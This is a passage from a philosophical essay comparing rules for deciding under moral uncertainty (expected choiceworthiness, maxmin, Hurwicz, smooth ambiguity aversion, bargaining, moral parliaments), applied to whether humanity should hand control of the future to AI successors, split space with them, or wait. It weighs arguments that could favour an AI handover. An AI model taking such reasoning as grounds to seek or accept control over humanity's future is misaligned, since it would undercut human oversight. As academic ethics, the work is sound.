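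Szabo and colleagues propose two less fanatical rules. One removes up to a fixed share of credence from the top and bottom of each option's scores before averaging. With a share of 1%, this rule removes the human-centred score, whether it is −1,000 or −1,000,000, and favours handing over. The other ranks options by their median score, weighted by credence. Under this rule, no theory with less than half of your credence can consistently decide the ranking, but a theory with more than half always does. If you had a credence of 0.51 in a theory that slightly favoured handing over, the median would favour handing over even if every other theory implied that doing so would be a catastrophe. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a serious drawback of avoiding fanaticism in this way.

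### Theories with infinite stakes

Some theories have absolute prohibitions, which are hard to represent with any finite number. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which lying is better by 9.99 points, and 1% credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. Any positive credence multiplied by minus infinity is minus infinity, so MEC forbids the lie.

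Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. For any option, he can find one theory on which it is infinitely wrong and another on which it is infinitely right, so its expected choiceworthiness is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues admit that this "simply breaks MEC".

The worst-theory rule also fails when absolute prohibitions conflict. Suppose one theory absolutely forbids giving up human control, and another absolutely forbids ruling over autonomous machines. If you consider both, keeping control and handing it over each have a lowest score of minus infinity, so the rule can't rank them.

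MacAskill and colleagues respond that infinite and enormous stakes cause the same problem under uncertainty about facts, so the best solution to that problem will probably work for moral uncertainty too. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts this. One popular solution for factual uncertainty is to limit how high or low a person's utilities can go. A morally uncertain person can't put such limits on every theory, because on some credible theories each additional happy life adds as much value as the one before. If she has any credence in such a theory, its stakes can still grow large enough to determine what she should do. Baker also argues that equalising the theories' variance avoids fanaticism only by making MEC insensitive to what is at stake.

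MacAskill and colleagues also suggest that Doug consider two ways of comparing his theories. If a life matters equally on both theories, lying is infinitely worse on the absolutist theory than on utilitarianism. If lying is equally bad on both, saving lives is infinitely more important on utilitarianism than on the absolutist theory. A small credence in the second comparison is enough for MEC to favour lying. Considering both comparisons wouldn't help under the worst-theory rule, because the first would still supply the lowest score, however little credence Doug had in it.

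### Which theory is the most demanding?

In everyday ethics, a demanding theory is one that requires large sacrifices, such as giving most of your income to charity. The most demanding theory about succession might therefore be roughly the opposite of a human-centred one. It might be an impartial theory on which humans should give up the future to beings who would make better use of it.

In the table, the preference view makes this demand because handing over is worth 100 and keeping control only 10. But the view doesn't affect the choice under the worst-theory rule, because keeping control is only a missed opportunity on that view, and a score of 10 is no lower than the scores on the other views. A demanding theory determines the choice only if refusing its demand scores very low, which depends partly on where we set the theory's zero point.

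Suffering-focused views, which prioritise preventing suffering, can easily produce such low scores. Suppose that on one of these views a human future is worth −500, because it would contain billions of miserable people and farm animals, while a future of unfeeling successors is worth 0. If you add this view to the preference and complexity views, the lowest score is −500 for keeping control and 0 for handing over. The worst-theory rule now favours handing over because of a view that may not value anything the successors do.

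Once the human-centred view is included, the lowest score for handing over is −1,000, and you keep control. If you then multiply the suffering-focused scores by three, the lowest score for human control is −1,500, and you hand over again. So the result of the worst-theory rule depends on which theory has the most negative score, and the rule has no general bias towards humans. When theories with large negative scores oppose each other, small changes in how we compare them can reverse the decision.

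### The Jansenists and the safer opinion

Catholic theologians argued about a similar rule in the seventeenth century. They called the opinion that a law forbade an action the "safe" opinion. According to Catholic Answers' *Probabilism* (2019), the rigorists held that anyone in doubt must follow the safe opinion unless it was practically certain that the action was permitted. The Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement, adopted this rule, and its foremost defender was John Sinnich, an Irish theologian who taught at Louvain.

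Their main opponents were the probabilists, who followed the Dominican Bartholomew Medina. He taught that you may act on a probable opinion even if the opposing one is more probable. Pope Alexander VIII condemned rigorism in 1690. Connell reports in *Rigorism* that the pope singled out Sinnich's claim that it is unlawful to follow even the most probable of probable opinions.

People often use "tutiorism", from the Latin for "safer", as another name for rigorism. Connell, in *Tutiorism*, reserves it for a milder rule that appeared after the condemnation. This rule allowed people to follow an opinion in favour of liberty if it was "most probable". The Church never formally condemned it, but Connell says that all theologians now reject it. He argues that God would have imposed an "intolerable burden" on mankind and exposed good people to innumerable anxieties by requiring it.

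The condemnation is a weak argument by itself, because Rome had been in conflict with the Jansenists for decades over other doctrines and also condemned the opposite extreme, laxism, in 1679. The burden is a better objection. A person who followed the worst-theory rule every day would have to consider every theory on which eating, travelling or having children is gravely wrong. The objection is weaker if she uses the rule only once, to decide about AI succession, but then she needs to explain why this choice deserves a special rule.

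The analogy fails in an important respect. The rigorists could assume that one course was safe, because someone who wasn't sure that an action was lawful could usually refrain from it. With succession, no course is safe under every theory, because some forbid handing over to AI and others forbid refusing to.

The theologians did discuss obligations that pull in opposite directions. Catholic Answers gives the example of a priest who doesn't know whether Friday is over. He can't both eat meat on the grounds that it may be over and put off his Friday prayers on the grounds that it may not be. He can safely meet both obligations by skipping the meat and saying the prayers now. Humanity has no similar safe course, because it can't both hand over the whole future and keep it.

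Some of the theologians' other rules fit the choice better. If you knew you had incurred a debt but weren't sure you had paid it, the prevailing view was that you had to pay at least a share in proportion to the doubt. Dividing the future according to your credences would be similar. A later system, compensationism, let you risk breaking a doubtful law if the benefit was large enough relative to the law's importance and its probability of applying. This resembles MEC, but compensationism won few supporters.

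### Leaving out theories with little credibility

The simplest reply to the charge is to exclude theories with very low credence. In the main example, any credence threshold above 0.001 excludes the human-centred view and reverses the decision.

Using a threshold doesn't require you to be certain that those theories are false. Jacob Ross suggested a stronger remedy for MEC, arguing that it is irrational to have more than infinitesimal credence in a theory extreme enough to swamp the others. MacAskill and colleagues think such low credence would be overconfident, since Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe arguably held absolutist views. A threshold lets you take their testimony seriously and still disregard the theory when deciding what to do.

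But adding a threshold loses one advantage of the worst-theory rule, which is that its verdict doesn't depend on how finely you divide the theories. Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and your credence in human-centred views is 0.04. If you treat them as one theory, it passes the threshold and you keep control, but if you split them into five equally likely theories about descent, culture and so on, each has a credence of 0.008, so all five are excluded and you hand over control.

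You could avoid this by ignoring the lowest-scoring 1% of your credence for each option, however many theories it covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that even sophisticated rules of this kind, such as "tail discounting", are open to money pumps, which are series of trades that a person accepts one by one but that are certain to leave her worse off.

The Encyclopedia also mentions that small risks add up. If you ignore an independent 1% risk 100 times, there is about a 63% chance of at least one disaster. This objection is weaker for moral theories, because a theory with a credence of 1% still has only a 1% chance of being true after you ignore it in 100 decisions. If it is true, though, you would be wrong in every decision where it mattered.

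A threshold is also awkward for someone who adopted maxmin because she couldn't settle on credences. If her credence in the human-centred view could be anything from 0.001 to 0.05, a threshold of 0.01 doesn't determine whether she should include it. She could include every theory that meets the threshold on at least one admissible credence, or only those that meet it on all of them, but she would need a further argument for either policy.

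The probabilists based their threshold on the quality of support. They allowed people to act only on "solidly probable" opinions, which needed arguments that could persuade many prudent people. Catholic Answers explains that the usual standard was support from five or six learned and prudent theologians who had reached the opinion independently. Authors who merely collected others' opinions didn't count.

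A standard like this is more principled than a bare number, because it depends on whether anyone has a serious case for the theory. It would exclude theories that somebody invented to win an argument, including those constructed for the fanaticism proofs. Critics of probabilism objected that you can easily find five or six serious authors who approve of lax opinions, and a philosopher could say the same about most positions in ethics.

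Neither kind of threshold would exclude human-centred views in practice, because many thoughtful people hold them. If someone has a credence of 0.2 in the human-centred view, and handing over scores −1,000 on that view, then handing over averages −140 across the theories, and MEC forbids it too. The worst-theory rule doesn't use credences, but in this case that doesn't change the decision.

### Admitting only impartial theories

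You might instead leave the human-centred view off the list because it is partial. The argument for this is good if the list is meant to contain only axiologies, since a partial view doesn't claim that a human future is better from everyone's point of view.

However, the decision is about what to do, and choiceworthiness covers every kind of reason for choosing an option. If loyalty to humanity might be a good reason to keep control, it matters to the decision even if it isn't part of an axiology. Anyone who excludes it would also need to explain why reasons of partiality should count when you choose between your child and a stranger but not when humanity chooses its successors.

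Ruling out partial theories wouldn't rule out every human-centred view either. Human species preservationism can be a claim about what is best from everyone's point of view, which isn't partial in this sense.

More importantly, this reply doesn't stop a single theory from deciding the choice. G and the suffering-focused view are both impartial, and either could still decide it alone. If the suffering-focused view is on the list, removing the human-centred one switches the worst-theory rule from keeping control to handing over. An impartiality requirement might be right for other reasons, but it only changes which extreme theory can decide the choice.

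### Accepting the verdict because succession is irreversible

One response is to accept that an unlikely theory may decide. Ross considered this response to fanaticism under MEC, and there is a respectable argument for it. Suppose you can either give a benefit to one of 1,000 people, chosen at random, or take a 1-in-1,000 chance of giving all of them a slightly larger benefit. Each person is equally likely to benefit either way, but would gain more from the gamble if it paid off. So the gamble seems better overall, even though it has a 99.9% chance of benefiting nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a general version of this argument, which works for any number of people and so for arbitrarily small probabilities.

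The Encyclopedia also gives an argument against fanaticism. Given a few modest assumptions, a person who fully accepts fanaticism must prefer some gambles to every outcome those gambles could have, which is very strange.

Even if the first argument succeeds, it supports MEC's version of fanaticism but not the worst-theory rule's. If the chance of benefiting everyone falls to 1 in 2,000, each person will prefer the sure benefit to someone at random, provided the extra benefit from the gamble is small. The argument therefore depends on giving a small probability its proper weight, whereas the worst-theory rule does not use the probability.

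Irreversibility looks like a better reason to treat succession as a special case. If humans keep control, they can hand it over later, but after a handover they may never get it back. Waiting could be valuable if it gave them time to learn which theory is right.

MEC can take account of this without maxmin. Suppose that by waiting you would learn for certain whether the human-centred view is true, and would hand over only if it is false. Waiting is then worth about 74.9, ignoring any loss from delay. If handing over scores −1,000,000 on the human-centred view, handing over immediately is worth −925, so waiting is far better. If it scores −1,000, handing over immediately is worth 73.9, so waiting is better only if the delay reduces the value by less than about one point.

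Under the worst-theory rule, waiting helps only if the human-centred view eventually leaves the list altogether. A person who keeps control "for now" would probably keep it forever and never use the option that made waiting attractive.

Refusing to hand over control can also be irreversible, because humans might go extinct before they do so, or build institutions that permanently exclude AI systems from power. Someone worried about irreversible mistakes therefore has reason to avoid both an immediate handover and a permanent ban, and to keep control in a way that lets later generations change their minds.

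## Which other rules could guide the choice?

Maxmin and MEC aren't the only rules for someone who can't settle on a theory of value. Some alternatives are less pessimistic than maxmin, while others don't rank every pair of options or compromise between the theories. The main example of unfeeling successors is a convenient test for all of them. Keeping human control scores 10 on each of the consciousness, preference and complexity views. Handing over scores 0, 100 and 50 respectively, and an equal split scores 5, 55 and 30.

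### Counting the best case as well

In the early 1950s the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested looking at both extremes. This idea, now called alpha-maxmin, uses a number α between 0 and 1 that measures your pessimism:

**H(A) = α × (lowest score of A) + (1 − α) × (highest score of A)**

If α is 1, this is the worst-theory rule. Keeping human control is worth 10 whatever α is, and handing over is worth 100 × (1 − α), so handing over wins when α is below 0.9. Keeping control wins only if the worst theory gets more than nine times the weight of the best one. The value of an equal split is between those of the other two options, except when α is exactly 0.9 and all three tie, so this rule never favours dividing on these scores.

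The rule averages a score from one theory with a score from another, so it needs levels and units that are comparable across theories. Only an option's highest and lowest scores count, so handing over could score 1 or 99 on the complexity view without changing the result. Like the worst-theory rule, this rule ignores credences, so an absurdly optimistic theory can now decide the choice as easily as an absurdly pessimistic one. It is also hard to see what could justify one value of α over another.

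### A curve instead of a minimum

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed a gentler form of ambiguity aversion in 2005. Applied to moral theories, their "smooth" rule requires a weight μ(c) for each division of credence c that you take seriously, and a curve φ that rises more slowly as value increases:

**S(A) = Σ μ(c) × φ(Σ c(T) × CW(A, T))**

The inner sum is the usual average across theories for one division of credence. The outer sum combines the results for all divisions. If φ is a straight line, the rule gives the same verdicts as MEC. The more sharply φ bends, the more the low averages count, and the closer the rule comes to maxmin.

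Suppose your credence in the consciousness view should be either 0.3 or 0.9, and you give each equal weight. You split the rest of your credence equally between the other views. The expected value of handing over is then either 52.5 or 7.5. Under credal maxmin you keep control, because 7.5 is less than 10. But if φ is the square root, handing over is as good as a guaranteed value of about 25, which is more than 10, so you hand over.

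With a much sharper curve, φ(x) = −1/x³, handing over is only as good as a certain 9.4, and an equal split is best, equivalent to a certain 10.9. Keeping everything can't be the best option here under any smooth curve. Such a curve is almost straight over a small enough range, so giving the successors a tiny share is an improvement as long as the weighted average for handing over (here 30) is above the 10 from keeping everything. Maxmin still favors keeping everything because even a tiny share lowers the minimum.

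The rule requires the theories' scores to have comparable levels as well as units, because adding a constant to one theory's scores moves them to a different part of the curve. A more basic problem is that the rule requires exact weights for the possible credences, even from someone who couldn't choose between a credence of 0.3 and one of 0.9.

### Permitting more than one option

Under the maximality rule, you may choose an option unless some other option has a higher expected value on every admissible assignment of probabilities. If your credence in the consciousness view ranges from 0.3 to 0.9, handing over is better than keeping control at 0.3 and worse at 0.9, so the rule permits both. It also permits the split, which is better than keeping control at 0.3 and better than handing over at 0.9. If the range were 0.2 to 0.6, handing over would be best throughout, and the rule would require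 it.

Maximality requires the theories to have comparable units but not comparable levels. It compares options at one division of credence at a time, so a constant added to all of one theory's scores cancels out. If you allow every possible division of credence, the units don't need to be comparable either, because one option then rules out another only if it is better on every theory.

Mogensen gives maximality a qualified defence in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019). According to the forum post *Summary: Maximal Cluelessness*, the rule's main attraction for him is that it doesn't produce a preference where the evidence supports none. He finds maxmin extremely restrictive. He admits that maximality can permit an option that isn't best on any admissible assignment. An equal split that wasted one point of value would be an example. A "liberal" rule avoids this, but he thinks it has worse problems.

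The best-known case against maximality comes from Adam Elga. Suppose the probability of some claim could be anything from 10% to 80%. Someone offers you bet A, which pays $15 if the claim is false and costs you $10 if it is true, and then bet B, which pays $15 if the claim is true and costs you $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But bet A has an expected value anywhere from +$12.50 to −$5, and bet B anywhere from −$7.50 to +$10, so maximality permits you to decline A and then B. Someone who followed maxmin and looked ahead would take both. A commenter on the summary suggests judging whole portfolios of actions instead of one action at a time, which works when you know in advance that you will be offered both bets.

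Maximality may also permit too much. Mogensen compares a malaria charity that saves a child's life for roughly every $5,000 with one that grants a sick child's wish for about $7,500. Saving lives affects population size and perhaps the risk of extinction, and nobody knows whether those effects are good overall. Maximality therefore arguably permits giving to either charity. The philosopher Richard Chappell replied that we should reject imprecise credences if they lead to conclusions like this. Mogensen partly agreed, but he was more inclined to blame maximality for giving some probability assignments too much weight.

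*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* adds that the boundary between admissible and inadmissible probabilities is vague, so the verdict can depend on exactly where you draw it. In the succession example, you must hand over control if the top of your range is 0.86 but may keep it if the top is 0.88. You could instead weight each probability assignment by your confidence in it, although Mogensen and David Thorstad examined some rules of this kind and weren't convinced.

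### Bargaining between theories

Another approach treats moral uncertainty as a disagreement to settle instead of a gamble to evaluate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, imagine that the theories bargain with one another over what to do. It helps to picture a representative for each theory. The disagreement point, d, is what happens if the representatives fail to agree. They choose the option that maximises the product of their gains over that point, with each gain raised to the power of your credence in the theory:

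**N(A) = Π (CW(A, T) − CW(d, T))^c(T)**

The product has one factor for each theory, and the representatives consider only options that leave none of them worse off than at d. This rule is a version of a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining between people.

The formula needs no comparisons between theories. A constant added to one theory's scores cancels out in the subtraction. Multiplying one theory's scores by 20 multiplies N by the same amount for every option. Splitting a theory into several identical copies makes no difference either, because the copies' exponents add up to the original exponent.

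However, the solution depends heavily on the disagreement point. The table shows how the disagreement point changes it if you have equal credence in the three views and can give the successors any share of the future.

| What happens if the representatives fail to agree | Successors' share of the future |
|---|---|
| Every theory gets its own lowest available score | 67% |
| A lottery picks one theory to decide, with odds equal to your credences | 67% |
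| The universe is left empty | 61% |
| Humans keep control | 0% |
| The successors take over | 100% |

In the last two rows, somebody already has what she wants and can veto any change. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss the first two disagreement points, along with others such as "doing nothing", but find no compelling reason to prefer any of them. The bargaining is only a metaphor, so there is no fact about what would happen if it broke down. For succession, the disagreement point could be whatever would happen without a deliberate decision, but that outcome would reflect who has power, which seems a poor reason to favour a theory of value.

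Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also point out that maximising N is the same as maximising the average logarithm of the gains. Logarithms rise more slowly as gains grow, so the rule favours options that every theory rates fairly well. This caution applies only to uncertainty about which theory is right, though it may sound like the caution that attracts people to maxmin. In the first row of the table, the rule ranks two options equally: giving the successors two thirds of the future, and a lottery with a two-thirds chance of giving them all of it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this is the wrong kind of caution. People who want to split a charity budget between two causes generally wouldn't be just as happy to toss a weighted coin for the whole amount.

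The rule resists fanaticism better than MEC does. Scoring a handover at −1,000,000 instead of −1,000 gives a human-centred view no extra influence. If the disagreement point is each theory's lowest score, a credence of 0.001 in that view leaves humans with 0.1% of the future when all your other theories favour the successors. But if the disagreement point is human control, the same view can block any handover. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that the rule isn't completely immune to fanaticism, and that its immunity depends on the disagreement point.

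They raise a further objection, which they call the problem of small worlds. Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a budget to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing and strongly favours reducing extinction risk, while common-sense morality strongly opposes killing and slightly favours helping homeless people. If she considers the decisions together, the bargain is to let the two die and fund extinction-risk reduction, a combination both theories rate highly. If she considers them separately, the rule tells her to toss a coin each time. If AI succeeded humanity gradually, this problem would arise constantly.

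In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of MEC that equalises the theories' range or variance. In the version published in a journal in 2024, they leave open which approach is better.

### Parliaments and property rights

Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of a moral parliament in 2006. In the version that Newberry and Ord (2021) describe in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, each theory has delegates in proportion to your credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

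Proportional chances voting protects minorities. Under majority rule, delegates for the preference and complexity views could hand everything to the successors and ignore the delegates for the consciousness view. With proportional chances, the consciousness delegates, who make up a third of the parliament, have a one-in-three chance of keeping humans in control, which they can use to bargain. The parliament doesn't require anyone to compare values across theories, but its decision depends on procedural details that Newberry and Ord leave partly to common sense. If the delegates don't reach a deal, the parliament could also settle the future of civilisation by lottery.

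You could also divide resources instead of votes. In the "property rights" theory in a 2022 report for the Happier Lives Institute, each moral theory has a representative who owns a share of your resources proportional to your credence in that theory, and can spend or trade it. The report criticises Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's rule for penalising caution. Suppose you have 60% credence in a risk-averse theory that favours global health and 40% in a theory that favours future generations and isn't risk-averse. Bargaining can then give global health only half of your money, because its representative will accept less to avoid the chance of getting nothing.

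*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) combines property rights with Nash's formula. The disagreement point is the proportional division, so the representatives depart from it only for a deal that benefits them. Suppose Jane is evenly split between a theory on which creating people is good and one on which it is wrong. If half her money goes to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the effects cancel out. Both representatives would do better by giving everything to a malaria charity, which each theory rates as second best.

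On the main table, this rule gives the successors two thirds of the future if you have equal credence in the three views. No deal improves on that, because whatever helps the preference and complexity views hurts the consciousness view. The rule also requires no comparisons between theories. Its drawback is that a theory on which almost everything is at stake gets no larger a share than an equally likely one that barely distinguishes the options.

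If the future can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each representative a lottery ticket with a chance of winning equal to your credence in her theory. If the representatives don't reach a deal, handing over has a two-thirds chance of winning. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about whether holding the lottery is acceptable, so they offer a second version in which you choose the option most likely to win, which in this example means handing over everything.

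They also reply to the problem of small worlds by saying that you should bargain over the plans you can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both her choices together, so she should. This reply helps less with succession, because no government can now decide on a plan that covers the next thousand years.

### Dividing near and distant space

Deals are much more attractive when theories value different parts of the future. Suppose you have a credence of 0.3 in a human-centred view and 0.7 in an impartial one. Out of 100 points, the human-centred view assigns 90 to nearby space and 10 to everything else. The impartial view assigns 1 to nearby space and 99 to the rest, because the rest is much bigger. If each representative takes a share of both regions proportional to your credence in her view, the human-centred view scores 30 and the impartial one 70. If humans get nearby space and the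 successors get the rest, the scores rise to 90 and 99.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which people with common-sense values make the Milky Way into their utopia and total utilitarians use the other reachable galaxies. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog goes further and would let AI systems decide how to use distant space. People might agree partly because distant space would take so long to reach that anyone who cares little about the far future would lose little by giving it up. However, Bentham's Bulldog concedes that most people might be horrified if the best use of those galaxies turned out to be creating vast numbers of lives barely worth living.

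This bargain is less useful for uncertainty between the consciousness, preference and complexity views. The location of value doesn't matter on any of them, and on simple versions of each, twice the resources can produce twice the value. Forethought expects little gain from trade between such views. The exception would be a "hybrid good", such as successors who are blissful, get what they want and build a complex civilisation. But if the most efficient way to produce bliss is very different from the most efficient way to satisfy preferences, a compromise may achieve little more than dividing the resources and using each share to pursue one view's goal.

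Bargaining also creates an opportunity for threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless a person who does care gives up resources. Forethought warns that if bad outcomes weigh more heavily than good ones, carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the future's value.

Division can also fail because some people regard control as all or nothing. Suppose a sovereignty view scores full human control at 10 and any sharing of control at 0, even if the successors get only one distant galaxy. Division did well under the worst-theory rule when we multiplied the consciousness scores by 20, with a lowest score of 30 for the equal split, 10 for keeping control and 0 for handing over. Adding the sovereignty view reduces the split's lowest score to 0, so keeping control becomes the best option under the rule. Offering humans a larger share can't help,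 because the sovereignty view scores even 99% of the future at 0. If we also add a mirror-image view that scores anything less than full successor control at 0, every option has a lowest score of 0 and the rule can't rank them.

Under MEC, a credence of 0.01 in the sovereignty view would lower the average for the split by only 1%. Under Kaczmarek and colleagues' rule, the view's representative would have almost no bargaining power. She already loses everything under the proportional division, and nobody would offer her the only deal that could be better for her.

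### Waiting

A fourth option is to keep control for now and decide later. Suppose people would learn for certain which of the three views is right and then choose accordingly, but the delay would reduce the successors' possible achievements by a tenth.

| Option | Consciousness | Preference | Complexity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep control permanently | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hand over now | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
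| Wait, learn, then choose | 10 | 90 | 45 | 48.3 |

Waiting is at least as good as permanent human control on every view. With credences in the consciousness view from 0.3 to 0.9, maximality would rule out permanent control and an equal split but still permit an immediate handover. Alpha-maxmin favours waiting if α is between 0.5 and 1. MEC slightly favours handing over now, but would favour waiting if the delay reduced the successors' achievements by less than about 6.7%. If people would learn nothing by waiting, they would face the same choice later, with some of the value lost.

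The loss from delay depends on the axiology. On the preference and complexity views, the loss is the satisfied desires and the complexity that the successors would have produced in the meantime. On the consciousness view, there is no loss if the successors would be unfeeling, but there could be a large one if they would be happy. People alive today could also miss out on medical advances, although they might get many of these from AI systems that humans still control.

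To keep both outcomes open, humans would have to avoid extinction, a permanent ban, and a gradual loss of control while they deliberate. Bentham's Bulldog worries that preventing a handover in the short term makes it less likely ever to happen, but still wants AI systems to meet several conditions before any handover. They should show no sign of hidden motives, be good at philosophy and willing to revise their values, have stable preferences, and succeed at lower-stakes jobs such as running a company. The list doesn't include evidence of consciousness, which would be the most important condition on the consciousness view.

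Delay could also make it harder to divide the future. Forethought points out that if people bargained now, many could get most of what they want from a modest amount of resources. Once they are extremely rich, they will already have those things, and their remaining desires may be for ever more galaxies. This is a reason to agree early on who gets which regions, even if the handover comes much later. But an early agreement could lock in mistakes that people might have corrected if they had waited.
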